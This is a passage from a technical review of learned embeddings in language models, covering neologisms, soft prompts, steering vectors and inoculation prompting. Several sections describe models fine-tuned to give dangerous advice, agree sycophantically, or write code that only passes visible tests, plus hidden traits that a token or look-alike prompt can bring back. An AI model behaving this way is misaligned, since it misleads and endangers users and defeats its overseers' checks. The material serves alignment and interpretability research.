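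The researchers then asked Gemma ordinary questions followed by "Give me a lack answer". The answers averaged 15.8 sentences, compared with 42.9 without it. The training answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so the request closed 65% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. Gemma's recipe for tiramisu shrank to a few fragments: "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request also cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never received the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

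Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, an ordinary word that affects the model as the neologism does, though people see no link between the two. According to the blog post, "lack" fits better than the obvious description, because asking Gemma for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone.

The result with Gemini shows that the effect doesn't depend on the new embedding. It must come from something both models learned about the English word, perhaps from similar training data, since Google developed both. But "machine-only" may be too strong, because a person who had to give a "lack answer" might well guess that it should leave things out, and Hewitt and colleagues did not test this with people.

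### How to ask

In the later experiments, the prompt asks for five synonyms, sometimes adds "I am trying to understand your behavior", and ends with the request used in training, "Give me a ___ answer", so that the neologism has its usual effect. Hewitt and colleagues also write the start of Gemma's reply, up to where the list begins, and Gemma continues from there.

The forced opening stops the model from avoiding the question. In a later experiment without one, a Qwen model often treated its new word as a typo. But the forced opening also makes the model produce five synonyms whether or not it understands the word, so a confident answer isn't evidence that it does.

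Because single words can convey only so much, Hewitt and colleagues also wrote a questionnaire with twelve questions, made up of four requests in three versions each. The requests were to list synonyms, describe what answers of this kind are like, describe the sentiment with which Gemma would respond, and write an instruction that would cause its behaviour. One version of each request gave no reason for asking, another said the user wanted to understand Gemma's behaviour, and the third said the user wanted to understand Gemma as a language model. All twelve questions had forced openings.

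Gemma also answered almost the same questions without the neologism. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned both sets of replies into a single instruction, which served as the long description in the plug-in evaluation. For flattery, the instruction was to compliment the user's intelligence or question, describe one's own answers in superlatives, and express delight at being able to help.

### Why examples might be enough

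Experiments with fine-tuned models had already shown that a model trained on examples of a behaviour can learn to describe it as well as perform it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its food, although no training document contained this information. Models fine-tuned on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write its definition, but they failed on other functions.

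To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers trained the model on 19 functions and checked how often it gave one function's definition when they asked about another. If the model had merely learned to pick one of the 19 definitions at random, it would have given a function's definition equally often whether they asked about that function or a different one. Hewitt and colleagues report no such comparison, which would show, for example, how often Gemma's description of its word for refusals also fits its word for wrong answers.

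Fine-tuned models can also describe their own tendencies. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 first on data that makes a model broadly harmful and then on data that reverses the effect. The model rated itself significantly more harmful after the first stage than before fine-tuning or after the second stage.

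In those experiments, fine-tuning changed the models' weights, but Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that a frozen model can do something similar. They trained a single vector for Gemma 3 12B and added it to one layer's activations, only at the tokens of the code name for a city or function. Gemma could then answer questions about what the code name stood for. For functions, early layers worked best. A neologism works similarly, with a vector that acts at the position of one word, but the vector enters at the input instead of in a later layer.

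Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the concept and that many of its mechanisms use that representation. On their account, training moves the activations towards the representation because this improves the model's answers in training, and the mechanisms for talking about the concept respond as well. A vector that makes Gemma flatter people could therefore also help it describe flattery.

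However, a correct description does not show that training found the model's usual representation. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function from different random starting points, the vectors were not very similar. They also differed from the most obvious candidate, the activations for the function's real name minus those for the code name.

Some apparent self-descriptions may also have a simpler cause. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used a steering vector to make a model take risks, then asked it for one-word answers to questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. All of its answers counted as self-aware. But a vector that makes words about risk more likely would produce the same answers without giving the model any knowledge of itself. Wang and colleagues found signs of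 such an effect. The output tokens closest to one of their vectors for cautious behaviour included "cautious", "lowering" and "reductions".

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the ability was specific to each subject. Steering vectors for risk-taking had almost no similarity to those for writing insecure code, and swapping one kind for the other produced self-aware answers in only 10% to 22% of cases. The models therefore don't seem to have relied on a general ability to inspect themselves. Gemma's descriptions of its neologisms are harder to explain as the result of a few words being likely, because they are free text, often several sentences long.

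### Scoring the descriptions

Like the tests of the neologisms, plug-in evaluation measures how much of the gap between the default answers and the training answers a description closes. For flattery, Gemma's default answers scored 1.6 out of 10 and the training answers 8.5. The long description also produced a score of 8.5, so it closed 100% of the gap. The first synonym, "unmatched", produced a score of 2.8, so it closed (2.8 − 1.6) / (8.5 − 1.6) = 17%. The table shows the results for all seven concepts. The best synonym is the highest-scoring of the 5 to 10 that Gemma listed.

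| Concept | Neologism | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | "detailed", −1% | "voluminous", 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | "exact", 36% | "identical", 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% | "statement", 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "solitary", 2% | "single", 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unmatched", 17% | "unparalleled", 33% |
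| Refusal | 95% | 76% | "ineffective", 23% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | "small", 13% | "tiny", 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

On average, the long descriptions did almost as well as the neologisms. Single words did much worse, and the figures for the best synonyms are somewhat inflated because Hewitt and colleagues picked them using the test scores. The most natural synonym on the list, "detailed" for long text, did not make Gemma's answers longer. Hewitt and colleagues give two different averages for it, 733 and 773 words, both below Gemma's default of 778.

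### Synonyms of the starting word

Many of the synonyms describe the word whose embedding the neologism started from, rather than the trained behaviour. Four of the neologisms, including the one for "like", started from "single". Gemma's synonyms for the "like" neologism were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Its list for flattery included "unique", "distinct" and "individual", and its list for refusals included "element", "component" and "unit". The neologism for short text started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding".

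Hewitt and colleagues do not comment on this pattern, but it is consistent with other learned embeddings. After training, most of the vectors in Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts were still closest to the token they started from, as was the token that Africa and Holmes trained. Gemma's neologisms may likewise have kept much of their original meaning while training added a component that changes the answers. Asking for synonyms would then partly bring out the original word.

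The starting words don't fully explain the answers. "Unrivaled" combines being the only one with praise, and "nonfunctional" has little to do with "single". Park and colleagues started their neologisms in Mistral 7B from a different word, "general". For the neologism that produces answers for children, Mistral gave the synonyms "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". For the one that produces short answers, it gave "brief", "succinct", "momentary" and "fleeting". None of these means "general". "Momentary" and "fleeting" describe short periods of time, which no training example was about, so Mistral seems to have treated the vector much like an ordinary word for brevity.

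Mistral sometimes answered with words that don't exist, such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that Mistral was trying to write the neologism itself, which their program allowed, but had not learned how because the word never appeared in the training answers.

### Comparing the synonyms with other words

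Starting words also matter for the claim that Gemma's synonyms are machine-only. "Exact" closed 36% of the gap for short text, but "accurate", the starting word, closed 27%, and its effect on Gemma existed before any training. Gemma may write less when asked for exactness, whatever the neologism has come to mean.

A test with random words would provide a more general comparison. Gemma's default answers run to more than 40 sentences, so almost any unusual request might shorten them. Hewitt and colleagues do not report such a test, but some of the listed synonyms had so little effect that they can partly take its place. Answers averaged 42.8 sentences when the request used "record", 37.1 with "citation", 13.1 with "assertion" and 7.0 with "statement", so the form of the request can't be the only cause of the shorter answers. In the test of refusals, "component", "unit" and "segment" scored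 1.4 or 1.5, close to the default of 1.3, and "nonfunctional" scored 4.7.

These differences show that the effect depends on the word, but people could have predicted some of them, since a statement is usually one sentence long and something nonfunctional doesn't do its job. The synonyms for wrong answers, "small", "tiny", "little", "mini" and "micro", are stranger, but all five raised the score for wrongness from 1.3 to between 2.2 and 2.8. Because their effects were similar, random adjectives might have done the same.

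Other research confirms that ordinary words can affect models in ways people don't expect. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for such words using a single gradient, the first step in learning an embedding. They took texts that a model had written with a word such as "enthusiastic" in the prompt, and calculated how the embedding of the prompt's first token would have to change to make those texts more likely without the word. They averaged this gradient over 100 prompts and predicted that two words with nearly the same average would affect the model in similar ways. They then compared these predictions with the judgments of human annotators.

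When Jones and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" text, it was more dishonest than the model's default text in 97% of cases, by their evaluation. When Llama edited a text to be "humorous", the result was more demeaning every time. They also tested pairs of words that people consider unrelated or opposed, without using the gradients to select them. None of these pairs had a success rate above 90%, whereas 23% of the pairs selected with gradients for Llama did. A similar comparison for neologisms would show whether asking a model for synonyms finds unexpected effects more often than trying words at random.

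### Descriptions that work without being accurate

The description that scored highest in the plug-in evaluation seems to be wrong. Gemini summarised the neologism that produces incorrect answers as an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters, avoid complete sentences and make spelling mistakes. This description closed 127% of the gap, more than the neologism itself. Random characters don't answer a question correctly, but the training answers followed an instruction to be factually wrong or fatally flawed, which is a different behaviour. Gemma could also produce a flawed answer of the trained kind. In one reply to the questionnaire, it excitedly proposed using "a really, really, *really* big spoon" to measure the water in a glass.

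A judge that scores only wrongness can't distinguish a confident mistake from gibberish. The summary for refusals has the same problem. It describes vague, incomplete replies with odd symbols and doesn't mention the excuses in the training answers, yet it closed 76% of the gap. Plug-in evaluation shows that a description moves the model's answers in the right direction on one scale. A stricter test would compare the answers themselves, for example by asking readers to distinguish those produced with the description from those produced with the neologism.

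Text can also affect a model through its form instead of its meaning. Africa and Holmes cite a study of fine-tuned models in which sentences that resembled a training prompt triggered harmful behaviour even when they meant the opposite. The result may not carry over to Gemma, because those models had learned to respond to a prompt of that form, while Gemma's weights stayed frozen. But it shows why a description can work without being accurate.

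Gemini could also have worked out the concept from the style of Gemma's replies. Every question in the questionnaire ends by asking for an answer of the trained kind, so the replies display the behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini did this with "like". When they asked Gemma what such answers are like, it described "a single, focused thought", which again fits the starting word. But several of its replies were full of "like", and the summary included an instruction to use the word often.

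The replies about flattery follow a similar pattern. When Gemma was asked to describe flattering answers, it called them robotic and overly formal in one reply, and playful and evasive in two others. It came closer when it described its sentiment, promising "a touch of playful admiration". But most of the evidence for flattery was in the compliments it gave, such as calling the user "a brilliant and insightful person", and a reader could have guessed the concept from these alone.

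The neologism for single-sentence answers provides better evidence that Gemma can describe what it has learned. Gemma described such answers as complete sentences "expressed in exactly one sentence". This neologism started from "accurate", so the idea of a single sentence must have come from training. The starting word still seems to have influenced the description, since Gemma repeatedly wrote that the answer had to be an exact quotation and introduced one of its examples as an "accurate" answer.

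A simple control would show how much the self-descriptions contribute. Gemini could summarise ordinary answers that Gemma wrote with the neologism, instead of Gemma's answers to questions about the word's meaning. If the resulting instruction closed just as much of the gap, Gemma's explanations would have added nothing. In the blog post, Hewitt acknowledges that the conditions for self-verbalization are unknown, and asks whether it becomes less likely when a concept is less closely tied to particular words.

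### A neologism for a steering vector

A 2026 study used self-verbalization to find out what steering vectors encode. The author worked with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. To get the "evil" vector, the author prompted the model for evil and normal answers to the same questions and took the average difference in activations. With this vector added during generation, the model's answers got an average evil score of 92.9 out of 100 from a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini. But when the author asked the steered model to explain its own behaviour, its replies were partly incoherent.

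The author therefore trained neologisms and asked the model about those instead. The model's descriptions of a neologism trained on the original, prompted evil answers were evil, as expected. But a second neologism was trained on answers produced under the steering vector, and a language model summarised the descriptions of it as something like masochistic existential dread. Descriptions of the corresponding neologism for sycophancy were about warmth, and those of the one for hallucination were about mysticism.

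To check whether this happened because the second neologism had failed to learn from the steered answers, the author had the unmodified model read various answers, averaged its layer 20 activations, and projected the averages onto the "evil" vector. The answers produced with the neologism projected even higher than the steered answers it was trained on, by more than two standard deviations. The judge also rated them highly evil.

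The author then prompted the model to be "dreadful but not evil". The table compares the results.

| Answers | Evil score | Projection onto the "evil" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Produced with the steering vector | 92.9 | High |
| Produced with the neologism trained on steered answers | 80.2 | Highest of the three |
| Prompted to be "dreadful but not evil" | 18.7 | About as high as for the steered answers |

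Text can thus point strongly in the "evil" direction while containing little evil. The author infers that the vector is off target and mainly encodes dread, which leads to evil answers unless something prevents it. The result for sycophancy was similar but weaker. Steered answers scored 89.1, while answers prompted to be "warm but not sycophantic" scored 55.4 and also had high projections. For hallucination, the score hardly fell, possibly because the judge was too strict. It counted answers as hallucinations even if they corrected a false claim before playing along with it, such as one that said President Kennedy never met aliens and then imagined the meeting.

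The dreadful answers had high projections but a low evil score, which is good evidence that the vector responds to more than evil. This evidence holds even if the neologism's description was unfaithful, because the description only suggested what to test. The claim that the vector mainly encodes dread has less support. Answers prompted to be "evil but not dreadful" had projections only slightly lower than those of the dreadful answers. The dreadful answers also came from a single detailed prompt, while the original evil answers came from five vaguer ones, so the sizes of their projections are hard to compare. Untested themes might produce high projections too.

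Readers of the study explained the dread differently. One argued that the evil answers used to build the vector were theatrical. Evil people mostly talk like everyone else, this reader said, but a model that has to act evil probably imitates a theatre enthusiast playing a villain. The definitions in this line of research make that plausible. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts vectors for personas, describes evil entities as ones that "derive satisfaction from human pain" and act out of malice and hatred. If the evil answers were melodramatic and the normal ones were not, subtracting one from the other would leave melodrama in the vector. This would explain why the vector doesn't accurately represent evil.

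The same reader thought that warmth might accurately describe sycophancy in chatbots, since the most sycophantic ones have tended to talk to users like infatuated teenagers. When the author asked for synonyms of the sycophancy neologism, the model offered "crush", "smitten", "fascinated", "head-over-heels" and "heart-fluttering". If the reader is right, the vector may have captured the behaviour correctly, and the researchers' label would be misleading.

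Another reader doubted that the neologisms reveal how the model really understands the trait. The results might mainly show that steering vectors contain a lot of unintended meaning and that it is hard to train a neologism the model describes faithfully. This reader added that a projection measures only one direction in a space with many dimensions, so two sets of answers can match in that direction and differ in all the others. The neologism's scores are consistent with this doubt, since its answers were rated 80.2 for evil but the model's description of it put dread first and evil a distant second. A plug-in evaluation could help resolve this by asking plainly for existential dread, without the words "not evil". Evil scores near 80 would mean that the description accounts for the evil answers, while scores closer to 20 would mean that it leaves out most of what the neologism does.

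## What learned tokens do to the model's internal states

A model can misdescribe a learned token, and even an accurate description doesn't explain how the token works. Researchers have therefore measured how learned tokens change the activations in a model's layers. Soft prompts seem to have little effect on how a model processes a text and more effect on how it computes its answer. After further training, a neologism can put a model into an internal state unlike those that ordinary prompts produce, even if the model can't produce a correct definition of the word.

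### How well the layers separate categories

*The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to make Llama 3.1 8B sort sentences into five emotions: a written instruction, up to 40 solved examples, or a soft prompt of five vectors. The same sentences also fell into five topics and five kinds of intent, such as sarcasm, so the researchers could check how a prompt for one task affected the other two.

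They judged each layer by how easily its activations separate the categories. The activations for all the joyful sentences form one cloud of points, and those for the sad sentences form another. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate a few hundred points, so finding one proves little. The researchers therefore project the points onto a smaller number of random directions. They look for the critical number of dimensions, D\*, above which a boundary between one category and the rest usually exists. Their measure, manifold capacity, is

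capacity = P / D\*

where P is the number of categories. If the five emotions need 50 dimensions, the capacity is 0.1, and if they need only 25, it is 0.2. A higher capacity means that the categories are easier to tell apart.

Kirsanov and colleagues measured capacity both as an average over the sentence's own tokens, which reflects how the model processes the sentence, and at the last token of the prompt, where it prepares the answer. On the sentence's tokens, solved examples raised capacity in the early and middle layers, with a peak around layer 12 of 32, while the instruction had little effect. The soft prompt produced no such peak and changed capacity only in later layers. At the last token, the instruction raised capacity from about layer 8. The soft prompt took effect in later layers than the instruction or the examples, and capacity reached a level between theirs. The soft prompt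 also made the sentences much harder to sort by the categories of the other two tasks.

The soft prompts gave more accurate answers than the solved examples, although the examples separated the categories better. Accuracy also requires the output table to turn that separation into the right word. With five solved examples, accuracy ranged from under 10% to about 60% depending on which examples were used, while capacity hardly changed. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that soft prompts work mainly by matching the activations to the output table.

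They also write that soft prompts did not alter the representations in earlier layers, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. Activations can change without making the categories easier or harder to separate, and measuring capacity would not detect such a change.

### How an answer draws on a soft prompt

A soft prompt could influence an answer by changing how the model processes the input, or the answer tokens could take information from the prompt directly. Zhang and colleagues separated these routes for their 256-vector mathematics prompt by blocking some of the tokens from attending to it. They measured the prompt's effect by how much closer it brought the model's next-token probabilities to those of the retrained model. The prompt kept 80% of its effect when only the answer tokens could attend to it, and 33% when only the input tokens could. These figures add up to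 more than 100%, so the routes partly overlap.

The answer's tokens received information from the prompt mainly in early layers. This is compatible with the late effects on capacity, because information that enters early may not affect the choice of answer until later. Different tokens also received different information. When Zhang and colleagues gave every answer token the same average of what the tokens received at layer 5, the share of the effect that remained fell from 80% to 28%. The prompt therefore does more than a steering vector, which pushes every token in one fixed direction. These figures come from a single soft prompt.

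An experiment in *Late Prompt Tuning* (2022) suggests that a soft prompt loses some of its influence as it passes through the layers. A prompt inserted at layer 13 of a model related to BERT left more information about the correct answer in the last layer than one inserted at the input.

A learned prefix can take attention away from the input as a whole without changing how the remaining attention is divided among the input's parts, so two findings that seem to conflict can both be right. Petrov and colleagues showed that learned vectors can't change how a model divides its attention among the parts of the input. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that learned prefixes, which add vectors at every layer, do change the pattern of attention, and that longer prefixes change it more.

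Soft prompts can also help researchers find individual neurons related to a skill. In *Auxiliary Metrics Help Decoding Skill Neurons in the Wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed a trained prompt of 20 vectors after each question, so that activity at the prompt's positions could depend on the question. They then looked for neurons whose activity at those positions varied with the model's loss. In an arithmetic test, one such neuron was least active on multiplication questions that could be answered from the last digit alone. For 56510 × 52373, for example, a model can pick an answer that ends in 0. The researchers had not known that the test allowed this shortcut. They found a correlation but did not check whether the neuron causes the model to use the shortcut.

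### Inoculation prompting

The most detailed measurements of a neologism's effect on activations come from work on a method for limiting what a model learns from bad examples. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that a prompt asking for the unwanted trait during training can reduce this effect. In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. They added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, then removed it for the test. The model answered in English but still often used capitals.

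Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. A prompt that did not describe the unwanted trait failed to inoculate a model trained on insecure code.

The method's weakness is that anyone who types the training prompt, or something like it, can bring the trait back. Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the English prompt with a neologism, a new token, and deleted the token's rows from the model's tables after training. A user who then types the token's name gets only the ordinary tokens that spell it.

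### Training a word with six kinds of question

For each trait, Africa and Holmes collected about 1,000 requests, each with one answer that showed the trait and one that did not. They turned these into six kinds of question:

- Naming asks the model to name the behaviour in an answer, and the correct reply is the new word.
- Recognition asks whether an answer contains the behaviour that the new word stands for.
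- Comparison asks which of two answers contains more of it.
- Counterfactual questions ask which of several changes would remove it.
- Description asks for a sentence about the behaviour, and the sentence must use the new word.
- Directives ask for "a ___ answer", as in the experiments by Hewitt and colleagues.

Naming and description require the model to write the word, which is why the researchers also trained an output row.

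They chose this design after a pilot with two smaller Qwen models. A word passed if the model could use it to tell answers with the trait from answers without it, and if its comparisons seldom depended on which answer came first. Words trained only with directives failed in 11 of 12 combinations of concept, model and loss. Words trained with questions passed for every concept and model, except in one run where the comparisons depended slightly too often on the order of the answers. The pilot did not measure whether the directive-trained words could steer the model's answers, which is what directives train. The words that Hewitt and colleagues trained this way steered Gemma well, so a word can probably control a behaviour even if the model can't use that word to recognise it.

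### Hiding a trait behind a word

The main experiments used Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. After training the neologism, Africa and Holmes fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 5,000 examples. Half were harmful examples with the neologism as their entire system prompt, and half were clean examples without it. The answers in both halves included some historical background, a harmless trait that the models were supposed to learn.

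In the experiment on extreme sports, Qwen's advice had an average danger score of 0.89 out of 1 after fine-tuning without inoculation. The score was 0.12 with the neologism and 0.14 with an English label and some clean examples. The researchers also typed the English label, "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", or a close variant, and asked both inoculated models eight general questions. The model inoculated in English gave misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the model inoculated with the neologism.

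This drop did not require a trained word, since it also occurred in control models where the new token's rows remained exact copies of those for "thing". The table compares these controls with models that had the neologism or an English label. All the models were fine-tuned on the same sports examples.

| | English label | Untrained token | Neologism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned when the English label is typed, Qwen | 27.9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
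| The same, Gemma | 14.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| The same, OLMo | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Danger without any label, Qwen | 0.128 | 0.122 | 0.119 |
| The same, Gemma | 0.106 | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| The same, OLMo | 0.210 | 0.287 | 0.216 |

The English label brought back the trait about as little in the model with the untrained token as in the model with the neologism, because neither model had learned to connect the trait with that label. But typing "thing" to the Qwen model with the untrained token raised its danger score 0.47 above the original model's, nearly as much as the token itself did (0.52). In another control, where the new token had random rows, typing the letter "z" raised Qwen's score by 0.27. Neither "thing" nor "z" brought back the trait in the model with the neologism.

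The letter "z" probably worked because the untrained tokens had little content, so the models learned to respond to any one-token system prompt. In support of this, a typical random word reproduced 77% to 100% of the copied token's effect on the activations, but only 12% to 40% of the neologism's. This may also explain why an untrained token could inoculate, although Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless prompt did not. Half of the examples here showed good behaviour without the token, which taught the models to treat its presence as a signal.

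The neologism hides the trait without removing it. When Africa and Holmes put the deleted row back, the danger score rose to more than 0.5 above the original model's. Other attempts to recover the trait mostly failed on Qwen but partly succeeded on Gemma and OLMo.

### Sycophancy, harassment and a leaky boundary

The method failed for two other traits. One was sycophancy, which here meant agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Without any label, Qwen did this 27% of the time after inoculation with the neologism, compared with 30% without inoculation and 18% after inoculation with an English label. The trait had spread to the model's normal behaviour, so deleting the token could not remove it.

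The other was harassment, whose English label is itself an instruction to write a mean reply. Even the original Qwen model follows this instruction, and a hidden token cannot stop a model from following a plain request that it already understands. Under this instruction, Qwen's harassment score was 0.50 after inoculation with the neologism and 0.25 after inoculation in English.

A new token can also get its meaning from training the whole model. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" context, marked by a new token. They then fine-tuned the model on bad advice, using a system prompt that put the model in this context. Without that prompt, its average misalignment rate on six tests of broader behaviour was 17%, compared with 41% for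 a model that had not seen the documents. But prompts similar to the training prompt raised the rate again, and ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well.

The English around the token is a more likely reason for the weaker result than the one Africa and Holmes give, a lack of fine-tuning under the token. O'Brien and colleagues did fine-tune under the token. And when Africa and Holmes combined their own token with an English label, the trait stayed attached to the English part.

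### How isolated the token's state is

To find out whether typed text can have the same internal effect as the neologism, Africa and Holmes recorded each fine-tuned model's activations at the end of the prompt. They averaged these over the middle third of the layers and over eight questions about sports. They did this once with the neologism as the system prompt and then with each of about 1,040 typed prompts, most of them single random tokens. Their measure is

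isolation = (distance from the neologism's state to the nearest typed state) / (typical distance between neighbouring typed states)

where "state" means the averaged activations and the typical distance is the median. A value of 1 means that the neologism is as close to typed text as typed prompts are to each other. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the isolation of each typed prompt.

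| | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neologism, after fine-tuning | 7.9 | 2.7 | 22.4 |
| Neologism, before fine-tuning | 3.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Untrained copy of "thing", after fine-tuning | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Level that 95% of typed prompts stay below | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |

After fine-tuning, the neologism's state was outside the range typical of typed prompts in all three models. Gemma's 2.7 is the least convincing figure because tokens with random rows scored between 1.5 and 3.0. Gemma's other three runs scored higher, from 4.7 to 7.9.

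Before fine-tuning, only Qwen's neologism was isolated. In Gemma and OLMo, the separation appeared only when fine-tuning changed the weights, so the isolated state can't be evidence of a concept that those two models already had. The experiment also doesn't prove that typed text can never produce that state, because 1,040 prompts are a tiny sample of possible texts and few of them were longer than a short phrase.

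Isolation also did not guarantee success. In the sycophancy experiment, the token's state was well separated in both models tested (4.3 in Qwen and 30.8 in OLMo), but the trait appeared without the token.

The separation was absent in the first layer measured, emerged between 15% and 40% of the way through the network, and was greatest in the middle. This does not necessarily contradict the late effects that Kirsanov and colleagues found, because manifold capacity compares groups of sentences under the same prompt, whereas isolation compares prompts. A token could move the activations for every sentence a long way without making joyful sentences easier to distinguish from sad ones. The models with the neologism had also been fine-tuned to respond to it, while the model with the soft prompt was frozen.

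A token's distance from the word embeddings did not predict how isolated its internal state would be. OLMo's trained row stayed close to "thing", with a cosine similarity of 0.77, yet its state was the most isolated of the three. The random row was further from the vocabulary than any trained row, but its state was near those of typed prompts. Wayward soft prompts are another case where a token's position among the word embeddings is a poor guide to how the layers process it.

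### What the models said the word meant

Africa and Holmes added the sports word to each frozen model and asked the model for the word's meaning, a synonym and the closest English word. They collected 90 one-word answers per model and repeated this with the untrained copy of "thing".

Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance" (24 times), but it also gave "risky", "wrong", "careless" and "negligence" (14 times in total). Gemma gave mainly verbs, such as "understand" (30), "lied" (19) and "succeed" (14), none of which is about danger. OLMo gave "entity" (20) and "object" (16), much as it did for the untrained token. Qwen and Gemma had almost always given "object" for the untrained token, so training must have produced their other answers, even the irrelevant ones.

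Hewitt and colleagues got more accurate descriptions from a smaller Gemma model, but mainly with questions that asked for longer answers and also triggered the trained behaviour. Such questions might have revealed more about the sports word.

Fine-tuning changed what the word stood for, and Qwen's answers came to include "modern" (5) and "reckless" (3). When the researchers used the output table to read activations under the token, they found that "modern" and Chinese words for "originates from" and "began with" had become more likely in Qwen, as had "originated" and "Began" in OLMo. Such words often open a historical account, so the token had also learned part of the harmless trait that the model was supposed to keep without it. This would help explain why OLMo gave historical background in only 15% to 49% of its answers on the four main subjects.

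### Four separate abilities

A model that recognises what a word stands for may still be unable to produce the word, describe it or follow it. The table compares these abilities in the frozen models. The first two rows show ranges over several trained words, mostly for sports and finance. The other two rows cover the words' meaning and effect before fine-tuning.

| | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
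| Recognising the trait when asked about the word | 93–100% | 93–100% | 93–100% |
| Producing the word as a name for the trait | 69–100% | 44–65% | 69–100% |
| Describing the sports word | Partly about risk | Unrelated verbs | "Entity", "object" |
| Giving reckless answers when the word is the system prompt | Slightly more likely | No change | No more likely than with any other single word |

The word had only a small effect on Qwen's answers. It multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by 2 to 5, whereas the English label multiplied them by at least 55. Training may explain much of this difference, since only one of the six question forms asked for an answer with the trait. The test also used the word alone as a system prompt, which none of the training questions did. A prompt like "Give me a ___ answer" might have had a stronger effect.

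The neologism's success in inoculation is surprising because it steers the models only weakly. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) found in a small experiment that the more strongly a prompt elicits a trait before training, the better it prevents the model from learning that trait. A word with almost no effect on the frozen model should therefore give little protection. The neologism still protected all three models on sports and finance, probably because fine-tuning taught them to associate it with reckless advice. The word's meaning still mattered for some traits. In a programming task where the unwanted trait was writing code that only passes the visible test, OLMo cheated 66% of the time when prompted without any label after inoculation with the untrained token, compared with 6% after inoculation with the neologism.

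## How the method differs between kinds of model

Researchers have learned embeddings for image generators, masked language models such as BERT, generative language models, and vision-language models, which take images and text as input and output text. The procedure is almost the same for all four, but the kind of output a model produces limits what researchers can find out about a learned embedding.

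| | Image generator | Masked language model | Generative language model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the vector enters | The text encoder's embedding table | Among the words around a blank | Before or inside a text prompt | Among text tokens and image patches |
| Loss | Error in the predicted noise | Negative log-probability of the missing word | Negative log-probability of the wanted answer, sometimes with a preference term | Negative log-probability of the caption or answer |
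| Sign of success | New pictures show the object or style | The right word gets a higher probability | New answers show the behaviour | The text fits new pictures |
| Can people ask about the word? | No | Only by leaving a blank to fill | Yes, but the model may invent an answer | Yes, with the same risk |
| How to check a reading | Generate pictures from the proposed words | Predict accuracy on new sentences | Put the description in the prompt instead | Replace the vector with words or patches, or test a description |

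A picture can show many properties of a learned word at once, including some that nobody thought to test for. But viewers have to work out which features come from the word and which the generator would have produced anyway.

A masked model that only assigns probabilities to words in a blank can't make up an explanation, but researchers have to choose the words and sentences to compare, so they find only the distinctions they look for. Chat models can introduce ideas that were not in the questions, as Gemma did when asked about its neologisms. Some of these ideas were false, so Hewitt and colleagues tested Gemma's descriptions as prompts.

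The models also differ in which words a vector can affect. Masked models use the text on both sides of a blank. In the usual generative models, each token takes information only from earlier tokens, so a learned vector can't affect how the model processes anything before it. The vector's position therefore matters in models that take pictures as input.

### Finding objects in pictures

In September 2026, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple published *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, which trains soft prompts for object detection. The main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, converts a picture into patch embeddings, which are vectors of the same length as its token embeddings, and processes them in one sequence with the text. The model then writes the objects' positions as text. The researchers froze the model and trained one to three vectors, placed between the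 picture and a query that named the classes of object to find.

The experiment used 20 datasets, from aerial photographs to medical scans, with ten labelled training images for each. The score, mean average precision, measures from 0 to 100 how well the model's boxes and labels match the true ones. It averaged 10.8 without a soft prompt and 14.2 with one. The best of six LoRA versions also scored 14.2, but it trained 174.6 million numbers, compared with an average of 7,168 for soft prompts, and it reduced the model's accuracy on general questions about pictures by 35%. A specialised detector trained on the same images scored 35.7. On medical images, neither soft prompts nor LoRA scored far above zero, probably because the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

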